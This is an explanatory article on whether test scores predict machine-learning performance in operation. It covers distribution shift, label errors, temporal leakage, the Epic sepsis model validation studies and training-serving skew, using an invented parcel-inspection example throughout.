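# Checking evaluation data against real operating conditions: features, labels and representativeness

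## What a test score says about a model in operation

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Before deploying a model, an organisation usually runs it on examples that the developers kept out of training, compares the outputs with the known answers and computes a score, such as 88% correct. The organisation then uses the score to predict how well the model will perform in operation. Under the EU AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, testing data likewise serve to "confirm the expected performance" of a system before its release. The prediction can be wrong even when the score is calculated correctly, because the test examples may differ from the cases that arrive later. Checking evaluation data against real operating conditions means looking for such differences before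 anyone relies on the score.

In an invented example, a delivery company wants to find damaged parcels before they leave its depots. A camera above the conveyor belt photographs each parcel, a model computes a damage score between 0 and 1 from the photograph, and every parcel that scores above a threshold goes to an inspector. (The task is real. *Parcel3D* (2023) presents a method for detecting damaged parcels and reconstructing their shape from single photographs, and its conclusion still lists reliable real-world use as a challenge.) The model's features are the information it receives, here the pixel values. The label is the recorded answer for a parcel, "damaged" or "intact", which an inspector entered after handling it. The evaluation set, or test set, consists of 1,000 labelled photographs that the model was not trained on. The operating environment is all the conditions in which the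 model will be used, including the depots, cameras, lamps, staff and seasons. The target population is all the cases about which the company wants to draw a conclusion, say every parcel that will cross its belts next year.

### The estimate and its conditions

A loss is a number that expresses how bad an output is, given the label. In the simplest version a wrong output costs 1 and a right one costs 0. For a model f and n test examples with features xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the evaluator computes an average:

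test loss = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The company cares about a different quantity, the expected loss over cases (X, Y) from the target population P:

expected loss = E[loss(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

Developers can't observe the expected loss directly, so they have to estimate it. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, treats this as estimating a mean, like estimating the average height of a nation without measuring everyone. If the test examples are random draws from P, and the developers fixed the model before any contact with them, the test loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss.

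Developers who look at a test score, adjust the model and test again have begun to fit the model to the test set. Even without adjustments, a company that tests twenty models, each with an independent 5% risk of a misleading score, has a 64% chance of getting at least one misleading score. For tasks with a recorded right answer, *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) calls test error a reliable proxy for population error, but it finds no comparable standard for models that generate text or images.

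A test score can be any of several measures. Suppose that 80 of the 1,000 test parcels are damaged, and that the model flags 60 of them along with 100 of the 920 intact ones. Accuracy, the share of all outputs that are right, is 88% (880 of 1,000). Precision, the share of flagged parcels that are damaged, is 37.5% (60 of 160). Sensitivity, the share of damaged parcels that are flagged, is 75% (60 of 80). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random damaged parcel gets a higher damage score than a random intact one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives 0.5 as the value for a model with no predictive ability and 1 as the best possible. A model that labelled every parcel intact would reach 92% accuracy on this test set but find no damage, so the measure needs to be chosen before asking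 how well the score will hold in operation.

### Four ways the estimate can fail

If the test photographs came from one type of camera and the new depots install another, with heavier compression that smooths out creases, the same dent under the same lamp yields different pixel values. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, describe a fictional model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that works at one hospital and fails at the next. Analysts notice that the input data differ between the two sites and reweight them to match, but performance hardly improves. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which produces different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy is to calibrate the measurements. In summary statistics, a difference in equipment can look just like a different mix of patients.

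Labels can also be wrong. If a hurried inspector passes a crushed corner as intact, a model that correctly flags the damage is marked wrong. If the model also misses crushed corners, its misses are marked correct and the score comes out too high. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) distinguishes inaccurate records from two problems that better accuracy against the same records will not solve: a record can accurately describe something other than the property of interest, and it can exist for only part of the population. The parcel company has the second problem if inspectors open only the boxes that already look suspicious. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that in this situation a shift that seems harmless among labelled cases can hide a serious loss of performance in groups whose labels are systematically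 missing.

Even with identical cameras and perfect labels, the mix of cases in the test set can differ from the mix in operation. Suppose the parcel model is right on 90% of well-lit photographs and 70% of poorly lit ones. The developers collected most of their test photographs in a bright depot, so 90% of the test set is well lit. Across all the depots where the model will run, only 60% of photographs are well lit.

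Test set: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%

Operation: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%

The error rate rises from 12% to 18%, even though the model and its accuracy under each kind of light have not changed. At 10,000 parcels a day, that means 1,800 wrong outputs instead of the 1,200 the company had planned for. An evaluator who knows the two accuracies and the two mixes can correct the error rate with a one-line calculation. Statisticians have methods for harder cases, but all of them need some examples of each kind. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the startup used blood from university students as its healthy controls. A model could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. The chapter considers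 conventional methods unlikely to repair such data.

Chance also affects a test score. With 1,000 test photographs, an accuracy of 88% has a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. *Generalization in Classification* shows that the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many examples, and a margin of 1 point can take 10,000. Margins are wider for subgroups. The 70% accuracy in poor light comes from only 100 photographs and has a margin of 9 points, so anything from 61% to 79% is plausible. Poor light is four times as common in operation as in the test set, so the projected 82% has a margin of nearly 4 points, about twice that of the 88%. Ten times as many photographs in the same 90/10 mix would narrow both margins but would not close the 6-point gap between the two figures.

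The right interval width depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on a test's fixed questions from accuracy over the larger universe of similar questions. The second has wider intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. In NIST's data on 22 language models, some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not over the larger universe. A company buying a model for next year's parcels needs the wider interval.

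The margin of error on a test score can show that the sample is small, but the score can't show that the camera has changed, that the inspector was careless or that the data includes no winter. Developers commonly make the test set by splitting one dataset at random, so the training and test data share the same camera, inspector and season. Mukundan and colleagues point out that such a split can preserve the same artefact in both parts.

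A random split can make a test score much too optimistic. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise locations in a former silver mine from small distortions of the earth's magnetic field recorded by smartphones. They tested 112 model configurations in three ways and measured macro precision, the average of the precision for each location. The median was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 when the test data came from a phone that had contributed nothing to training, and 0.532 when both the phone and the person carrying it were new. Part of the gap comes from how the team cut up the recordings. In the extreme setting, each example was a window of 700 consecutive readings that began one reading after the previous window. Neighbouring examples therefore shared 99.86% of their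 content, and a random split put near-copies of most test examples into the training data.

Each of the three tests trained models afresh on different data, so these figures do not show how a single finished model declined over time. Platte and colleagues also tested finished models in the mine after 34 months, with a new person and a phone that had not been on sale when the models were trained. On the 42 location classes still accessible, 95% of the 299 repeated trainings reached a precision of at least 0.39. That is 16.5 times the precision of guessing, but far below 0.99. The random split was a poor guide even for choosing between models. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on it, those with higher scores tended to do worse on new phones and new people. The team therefore reports the random-split figure only as an upper bound.

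### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians classify differences between test data and operating data by which part of the distribution changes. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), stays the same. In winter, for example, more photographs are dim, but a given photograph is as likely as before to show a damaged parcel. The drop from 88% to 82% results from this kind of shift.

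In label shift, the share of each label, P(Y), changes while the appearance of each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. Suppose the company buys gentler conveyor belts and the share of damaged parcels falls from 8% to 4%, but damaged parcels look the same as before. Sensitivity stays at 75%, and the model wrongly flags the same proportion of intact parcels. Out of 1,000 parcels, it now flags 30 damaged and about 104 intact ones. Precision, the share of flagged parcels that are damaged, falls from 37.5% to 22%. A company that tracks only accuracy will not notice, because accuracy barely changes, from 88% to 88.6%.

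Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and labels. If the company decides that a torn outer wrapper now counts as damage, a photograph of one has a different correct label. Butler and colleagues describe how the group of patients labelled with sepsis changed when the criteria moved from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 definition. *Environment and Distribution Shift* uses an extreme case to show why concept shift is hard to detect. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight, unlabelled pictures would look exactly as before, so someone would have to collect new labels to detect the change.

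Real changes seldom fit one definition. The new camera in the parcel depots changes how damage appears in the data but not the share of damaged parcels. This is a fourth type in the scheme of Butler and colleagues, who consider combinations more common than pure types in healthcare. The names are most useful for reminding evaluators whether they must collect new inputs, new labels or both.

The theory of sample error predates concern about mismatch between test data and operating conditions. Starting in 1964, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis studied how much the error on a sample can differ from the error in the population when both have the same distribution. *Beyond the Training Distribution* traces covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira, and *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) credits Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues with the umbrella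 term "dataset shift". In 2019, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a well-known image benchmark, to check whether published results held on new pictures. The WILDS benchmark later showed, across ten datasets, that ordinary test accuracy overstates performance when sites, devices or times change.

### The operating conditions as part of the claim

The question of whether test data match operating conditions is easy to confuse with construct validity and with monitoring after release. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. This is a constant issue for benchmarks, which *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines as combinations of test datasets and metrics that represent a task or capability. A set of puzzles titled "reasoning" may match the puzzles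 that users send and still be a poor measure of reasoning. The parcel company has a small version of this problem if it cares about broken contents but its labels describe only dented boxes. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses "monitoring" for any measurement of a system once it is in at least partial working operation. Monitoring observes the performance that a test score is used to predict, and it catches changes that no one could have sampled in advance, but its results come too late for the decision to accept the model.

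*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues against using operational records as test data without further checks, and takes automated driving as its case. Companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report the miles driven and each disengagement, when the automated mode was switched off. Readers tend to rank the companies by these reports, even though each company chose its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy. Federal crash reports count incidents but omit the distance travelled, so a larger fleet looks more dangerous. Studies that divide crashes by miles do better, and the paper cites one that covers 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver. Even then, the comparison with human drivers holds only if geography, road type and operating conditions match. A parcel company that ranked its depots by customer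 complaints would face the same problems.

Lin and colleagues conclude that deployment conditions are part of the claim about a model, not a qualification to add afterwards. They ask evaluators to start with the claim, then write down the capability, the opportunities for failure, the conditions of use and how the records came about, all before looking at the data. Their position paper contains no measurements of its own, and they leave open how far the scheme applies beyond driving. The parcel figures still support their central point. The same model is 88% accurate for one mix of lighting conditions and 82% accurate for another, so "the model is 88% accurate" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the parcels, depots and lamps. Engineers of automated vehicles record such conditions as an operational design domain.

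## Whether a feature was known when the prediction was made

A claim about a model in operation must also specify when the model has to produce its output. The parcel model must score each parcel as it passes under the camera. Suppose the camera cannot see a parcel's underside, so the developers add features from the depot's tracking database, including a list of every scan. One parcel passes the camera at 14:02. At 14:10 a handler notices a crushed corner and carries the parcel to the repacking bench, where a colleague scans it at 14:20. When the developers export the database a month later to build their evaluation set, the export includes the 14:20 scan, which did not exist when the model had to score the parcel.

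Suppose the bench scanned 60 of the 80 damaged test parcels and 10 of the 920 intact ones. A rule that flags every parcel with a bench scan would then find 75% of the damaged parcels, the same share as the photograph model, with a precision of 86% compared with the model's 37.5%. On the live belt the same rule would flag nothing, because no parcel has been to the bench when the prediction is made.

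This is a case of leakage: the use, in building or testing a model, of information that will not be available when it makes a real prediction. A feature has valid timing if every record behind it existed, and the live system could read it, at the moment of prediction. Let a(r) be the earliest time at which the live system could have read record r. For a prediction at time t, the condition is:

a(r) ≤ t for every record r that enters the feature

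Leakage also occurs when researchers pick the most promising genes from the full dataset before splitting it, because the test cases then influence the model. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) traces concern about this biased selection back to 2002. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed leakage across scientific fields and described it as one contributor to a wider failure to reproduce results in machine-learning-based science.

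### Cutting the data at the prediction time

A check on timing needs a date for every record and a fixed order of operations. Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, set out such a procedure for models that predict, early in an online course, which students will fail or drop out. They call it LEAP, the Leakage-Excluded Early-Availability Protocol. For a prediction on day 14 of a course, it works as follows:

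1. Go through every source table (clicks, submissions, grades) and remove all records with a timestamp later than day 14.
2. Join the shortened tables, and only then compute totals and averages such as the number of active days.
3. Fit any scaling or other learned preprocessing on the training students alone, then apply it to the test students.
4. For each student and each group of features, store the latest timestamp among the records that the code read. This is the provenance time. If it is later than day 14, stop the run.

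Records have to be filtered by time before they are counted, because a total doesn't show when each event happened. If the parcel developers count the scans for each parcel first, they are left with a total of 4 and can't exclude the fourth scan, which was made at the repacking bench after the cutoff. Joins cause a similar problem when only one of the tables is limited to records from before the cutoff.

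Lê and colleagues measured the effect of breaking these rules on public records from the Open University in Britain. The data cover 32,593 enrolments in 22 course runs, and 47% of the enrolments ended in a pass or distinction. With only the first seven days of records, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) reached an AUROC of 0.72. When the team deliberately added later records, the same kind of model reached 0.97. Later assessment records alone were enough to reach 0.96. A plausible reason is that the "unsuccessful" group includes students who withdrew, so an assignment handed in later in the course shows that the student had not yet left.

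Under the strict rules, the best model reached only 0.86, even with eight weeks of records. The leaky "day 7" score of 0.97 was therefore higher than any score the team obtained without leakage, at any cutoff. A developer who knows roughly how hard the task is should find 0.97 suspicious, but one with no leak-free score for comparison might take it for a success.

The strict figures depend on the assumption that each grade was available from the day the student submitted the assignment. Lê and colleagues assumed this because the Open University data record submission dates but not when grades came out. They disclose the assumption, and without it their protocol would exclude grades. By day 56, the average grade was the most important feature in the best model. If tutors took two weeks to mark an assignment, some of the 0.86 came from grades that a live system would not yet have had.

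### When the timestamp is not the time of availability

LEAP compares the prediction time t with a record's timestamp, but whether the record was available at t depends on a(r), the time when someone could first have read it. In many databases, a(r) differs from the timestamp.

A backdated entry is the simplest case. A handler weighs a parcel at 14:00, writes the weight on a slip and types it in at 17:00 with the time 14:00. The record then passes a check of what was known at 14:02, although it didn't exist until 17:00. Corrections cause the same problem but are harder to notice. If a supervisor fixes a wrong weight the next morning and the database overwrites the old value, the evaluation set contains the right weight under the original timestamp, while the live model would have received the wrong one.

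Database designers solve both problems by storing two times for each fact: the valid time, when the fact held in the world, and the transaction time, when the database recorded it. An evaluator can then retrieve the table as it stood at 14:02, including its errors. A database that overwrites old values doesn't keep that earlier version, so the developers have to drop the affected fields, find old backups or start saving live inputs.

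Interpolation brings future values into a feature. Suppose a humidity sensor fails at 14:00 and an overnight job fills the gap with the average of the readings at 13:00 and 15:00. The filled-in value is timestamped 14:00, but half of it comes from a reading taken an hour later. A provenance check will catch this if the evaluator's own code does the averaging, because that code reads the 15:00 record, but not if the job ran upstream and left only the finished column.

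Any derived column can have the same fault, even when the training and test data are split carefully. Korkmaz simulated 40 people with three measurements each, using predictors that were mostly noise. With all of a person's measurements kept on one side of the split, the AUROC was 0.54, close to guessing. It rose to 0.92 when Korkmaz added one feature, the average of each person's outcomes, and left the split unchanged.

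A timestamp can also mark the start of a period even though the value depends on the period's end. In *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found this fault in the Temporal Graph Benchmark (TGB), a public benchmark that ranks models on forecasting how someone's activity will divide among several options. Three of the four datasets they audited have daily labels and record which music genres people play, which Reddit forums they post in and which cryptocurrency tokens they trade. The fourth records yearly agricultural trade between countries. As the test moves forward in time, it gives models the correct labels for earlier predictions, and many models use these labels as features.

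To find out when each label became knowable, Wang and colleagues compared samples of the labels with the raw records from the days around each timestamp. They found that each daily label describes a single day about five days later, not the following week as documented. A label dated Monday summarises Saturday, but the test gave it to the models right after they made Monday's forecast. On Tuesday, when they had to forecast Sunday, they already had Saturday's label, so the five-day forecast had become a one-day forecast.

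The trade data had a simpler fault. Every transaction in a year has the same timestamp, and the test gave the model all of them before it had to predict how that year's trade was divided. A program that only added up the transactions scored a perfect 1.000 on the benchmark's ranking measure, compared with 0.855 when it could use only earlier years.

Wang and colleagues then reran the tests with two changes. They held back every label until the period it describes had ended, and every raw record until the prediction time had passed. On the three daily datasets, methods that reuse past labels lost 3% to 17% of their scores, while methods that read only the raw records lost nothing. The order of the models also changed. NAVIS, the leading learned model, can run on past labels or on raw records. Its past-label version scored higher on all three daily datasets in the original test, but its raw-record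 version scored higher on all three in the corrected test. On the cryptocurrency data, the past-label version fell from joint first to seventh of eight methods.

After the correction, the raw-record version of NAVIS leads by 0.020 on the music data but by only 0.003 and 0.005 on the other two. Wang and colleagues tested no learned model other than NAVIS, and they kept the settings that its developers had chosen under the leaky test. Their own simple blend of past averages was first or joint first on the daily datasets both before and after the correction. Still, anyone who had used the leaderboard to choose between the two versions of NAVIS would have picked the weaker one for real forecasting, much as people choosing models for the silver mine would have been misled by the random split.

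### A feature that arrives in time but too late to help

Some features are known when the prediction is made but still make a model look more useful than it is. The best-documented example is in the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores a patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes during a hospital stay so that doctors can begin treatment sooner. Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records in many US hospitals, released version 1 of the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. One of the model's predictors is whether someone has ordered antibiotics.

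A doctor who suspects sepsis often orders antibiotics and blood tests before the patient meets the formal criteria. Those orders enter the record and raise the model's score. They were in the record when the prediction was made, so they would pass a provenance check. But the resulting alert only reflects what the doctor already suspected. To measure whether the model helps, an evaluator has to count only the scores that came before the doctor's suspicion. Hospitals don't record when a suspicion forms, so researchers use the time of the first related order instead.

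The first large independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), did not restrict its main figure in that way. It covers 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system and reports an AUROC of 0.63. Epic's own fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model raised alerts in 18% of the hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics, the patients for whom an alert could have made a difference.

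Three years later, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospitalizations at the same health system and varied when they stopped counting scores. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs that clinicians had recognised sepsis. Lactate builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The precision and sensitivity below are for the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6.

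| Scores counted | AUROC | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Until the first sign of treatment, if earlier | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model and the patients are the same in all three rows. In the last, version 1 does no better than guessing.

Earlier predictions are harder because less is known about the patient, so the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 does not by itself show that the model was copying doctors. The typical record held 22 clinical orders at the first sign of treatment, against 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without current orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09 suggests that much of version 1's drop of 0.15 came from the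 earlier timing. The remaining 0.06 is consistent with version 1 relying on orders, but the two models differ in other ways, so the subtraction is only a rough guide. The team also compared patients with similar numbers of orders and found that version 1 did worse before treatment at every level, though the gap was smaller for patients with more orders.

An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in other clinical workflows and had published evidence of better outcomes for patients. A model with poor discrimination could conceivably still help, for instance by prompting staff to look again at patients they had set aside, but results from Houston do not support that explanation. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments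 there. Among the visits with both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was 0 minutes.

### The second version

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaces version 1's method with a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past data. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran version 1.

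*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems when the team counted scores up to the time patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. No system's AUROC fell by more than 0.03. Among patients the model correctly flagged, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians' first order, depending on the system.

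On the same encounters, version 1 scored 0.65 to 0.84 on predictions made up to the time patients met the sepsis criteria. It did worse than version 2 at every site, including when measured against clinicians' recognition of sepsis. Version 1's scores are higher here than in the earlier Michigan results, so hospitals and methods account for part of the difference between studies. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* shows that the loss in performance before treatment also depends on the definition of sepsis used for the label.

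The result for version 2 is strong evidence that a sepsis model can do more than react to doctors' orders, but some features of the study probably make the result look better than it is or narrow its scope. The model can't score patients reliably in the first hour without a blood count, so the team excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases, and in operation they get no useful warning. The alerts were also live, so they could lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the model could have helped create the labels that counted its alerts as correct. A silent trial, with the scores hidden from staff, would have avoided this, but the hospitals relied on the alerts. Wong and colleagues answer that sepsis rates stayed at their historical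 level after the switch to version 2, and that version 1 had already been raising alerts in the same workflow.

All four health systems had tuned the model to their own patients, so the figures do not apply to an untuned copy. Even after tuning, the score threshold needed to detect 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one system and 37 in another. A hospital that used another system's threshold could miss many more cases than expected or receive many more alerts.

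### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

A model that issues a new score every 15 minutes produces 96 scores a day for each patient, so an evaluator has to decide what counts as one case. Most clinical studies give each hospital stay a single score, usually the highest before some cutoff. A longer stay then has more chances to produce a high score. Suppose the parcel company mounts cameras along the whole belt, and a model with no skill raises an alarm on a random 2% of photographs. A parcel that passes 5 cameras has a 10% chance of at least one alarm, and a parcel that passes 20 has a 33% chance. If damaged parcels tend to go round the belt more often, the model will appear to detect damage only because those parcels are photographed more times.

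Hospital stays differ in length in this way. In the Michigan data of Kamran and colleagues, patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours and the others 86. Counting every score until discharge gave the sepsis patients about three times as many chances of a high score, which may explain part of the 0.87. Stopping the count when they met the sepsis criteria, a median of 5 hours after admission, gave them fewer chances than the others, so the 0.62 and the 0.47 may somewhat understate the model's skill at any given hour.

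In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (June 2026) compared the two ways of counting on 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals near Boston, where an untuned version 2 was running with its scores hidden from staff. For the patient-level figure, they took the highest score in the 8 hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. For the prediction-level figure, they took the highest score of the previous two hours, at every hour from the second onwards, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC averaged over the hours was 0.62. At the threshold that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, there were 6 false alerts for each true one at the patient level and 24 at the prediction level.

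Part of the gap arises because the patient-level method uses information from the future. To find the 8 hours before sepsis, the evaluator has to know when sepsis will begin, which no doctor on the ward knows. The method also discards any false alarms from earlier in a sepsis patient's stay. In these hospitals, patients without sepsis typically left after less than 5 hours, so they had little time to set off false alarms.

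Version 2 does not always score 0.62 either. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour horizon. Their hospitals had tuned the model, and they did not average hour by hour as the Boston team did. Scoring individual predictions also requires choices, such as how far ahead to look, and Tuttle and colleagues do not claim that this method settles the question. The better unit depends on what the staff will do with the score. The patient is a reasonable unit if a high score puts someone on a watchlist once per stay, but if every high score interrupts a nurse, the prediction is closer to what the nurse will experience.

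Many hospitals reduce interruptions by muting further alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an 8-hour mute, the prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. They suggest that early false alarms, which were common in patients who later developed sepsis, silenced alerts that would have come shortly before the sepsis began. A hospital that plans to mute alerts therefore has to apply the same mute when it tests the model.

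## Whether features are computed the same way in operation

A feature can be available in time and still reach the model with a different value from the one in the evaluation set. Suppose the parcel model receives, besides the photograph, each parcel's depot and its weight from a scale at the start of the belt. Both are known before the parcel reaches the camera, so neither is a leak. But the evaluation set records one parcel's weight as 2.4, in kilograms, while the live system passes the model 2,400, in grams. Engineers call this training-serving skew, where "serving" means running a model on live requests. It occurs when a feature's value in the development data differs from the value the live system computes for the same case.

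The live system has the information but turns it into a different number, so the problem isn't leakage. If the two systems give the same parcel different values, covariate shift can't be the cause either.

### How the values come to differ

A feature's values usually differ between evaluation and operation because two different programs compute them. Developers work from a database export and can take hours. The live system has only a fraction of a second, so other engineers write a faster version. One version may fill in a missing weight with the average of 2.4 kg, and the other with 0. This mismatch doesn't cause a crash, because the model returns a score for any number it receives.

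In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured such differences at the University of Michigan's health system. Their model estimates each patient's daily risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. They trained it on a research database that receives records between a day and a week late, so they built a faster feed for live use. The model ran for a year with its scores hidden from staff. The team then extracted the same 26,864 hospital stays from the research database and compared the two versions of the data. Of the 8,070 yes-or-no features, 77% differed on at least one patient-day, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days.

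Some differences arose because the two feeds' code translated the same location codes differently. Others arose because records change after staff enter them. Doctors cancel or amend medication orders, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. Sharing code fixes only the translation differences. For medications, the team switched from orders to records of doses given, which arrive later but seldom change.

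The model's AUROC was 0.783 on the research-database version of that year and 0.767 on the live version. The difference is not statistically significant, and 188 infections is a small sample for detecting a gap of that size. The AUROC on the previous year's research-database data was 0.778, so changes in patients and care do not explain the lower live score.

A new camera or heavier compression changes a photograph's pixel values. A change of software can too, because libraries decode and shrink the same image file in slightly different ways. *SysNoise* (2023) reports the effect on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. It classified 76.6% of test images correctly when one library shrank the images by the same method in training and testing, but 72.1% when another library used a cruder method in testing. Switching methods at random during training kept accuracy between 75.8% and 76.4%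 under all six methods tried. Document classifiers similarly depend on the text-recognition software that supplies their input.

### Stored values that go stale

Some features take too long to compute for every request, such as the number of belt jams in the past ten minutes. The live system recomputes them at intervals and keeps the latest result in a store, where the model reads it. Rajula (2026), in *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag*, defines the age of a stored value as the time since the last moment whose events it covers. If events take a time L to reach the pipeline, the store refreshes every W, and each read waits d, then:

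L + d ≤ age ≤ L + W + d

With a lag of 1 minute, a refresh every 10 minutes and a negligible wait, the jam count is between 1 and 11 minutes old when the model reads it. Developers who compute the count from the complete log get a value that is zero minutes old, so the evaluation set contains fresher information than the model will have in operation.

Rajula measured what happens when a system limits the age of feature values and replaces any value that exceeds the limit with the last one that met it. The test used five features, artificial events and a fixed decision rule in place of a trained model. If the limit is below L + d, no value ever meets it. When the limits for all five features were that short, 92% of decisions in the simulation and 35% on a working pipeline differed from those based on perfectly fresh values. Once the limits were long enough for some features to meet them, the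 error rate fell to 0.4% in the simulation and zero on the pipeline.

These figures show the effect of a limit that the pipeline cannot meet, not the effect of staleness in general. A simulated system that waited for fresh values instead of using old ones was wrong at most 2.4% of the time, but it could take several seconds longer per decision.

The simulation also made one feature look fresher than it was in operation. It refreshed the feature every second and made a decision just after each refresh, so the feature never exceeded its age limit. In the working pipeline, refreshes and decisions were timed independently, and the feature exceeded that limit in 60% of requests. When Rajula randomised the timing in the simulation, the rate there also rose to 60%.

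### Checking types and ranges

The cheapest check compares each input with a schema, a written description of what every feature may contain. The parcel company's schema might look like this:

| Feature | Type | Permitted values | Missing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Number, in kilograms | 0.05 to 30 | At most 1% of parcels |
| Depot | Text | North, Central, South | None |
| Photograph | JPEG file, colour | 1,280 × 960 pixels | None |

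A program that applies this schema will reject weights of 2,400 and 0. It will accept most weights in pounds, such as 5.3 for a 2.4 kg parcel, because only parcels heavier than 13.6 kg would exceed the limit of 30.

The standard reference for automated checks of this kind is *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019, usually cited as Breck et al.), which describes a system used at Google. One difficulty was that machine-learning pipelines keep running when data take an unexpected form. By 2019, hundreds of product teams at Google were using the system to check several petabytes of production data a day. The reported benefits were earlier detection of errors, better models from better data, and fewer engineering hours spent on debugging.

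A schema contains only the rules someone has written down. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, most of them in banking, financial technology and e-commerce. Five groups tracked statistics on their models' input features, such as the share of empty values. Only two had turned knowledge of their field into explicit rules, for example that a customer's age must lie between 0 and 120. In five groups, people knew the criteria for a correct result but had not written them down, and one participant said that their colleagues were their monitoring tool.

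The incidents that focus group participants described show the limits of a schema. One team discovered after a few months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data, though every remaining row could have passed a check of types and ranges. Another team learned only from a sharp drop in the number of requests its model handled that an upstream feature was arriving empty. Focus groups record what people report doing, and seven sessions can't establish how common a practice is.

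### Comparing the same cases row by row

A value can satisfy the schema and still be wrong for the parcel in question. To find such errors, the team logs each input exactly as the model receives it, together with the parcel number, the time and the software version. It then computes the features for the same parcels with the code that produced the evaluation set, joins the two tables by parcel number, and calculates for each feature:

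mismatch rate = rows where the two values differ / rows present in both tables

Depot names must match exactly, but weights may differ slightly, say by up to 10 grams. The team must also count the parcels that appear in only one table. In Michigan, risk scores for 46 hospital stays differed by more than 0.5 between the two feeds, and in 41 of those stays the live feed had failed to run on many of the days.

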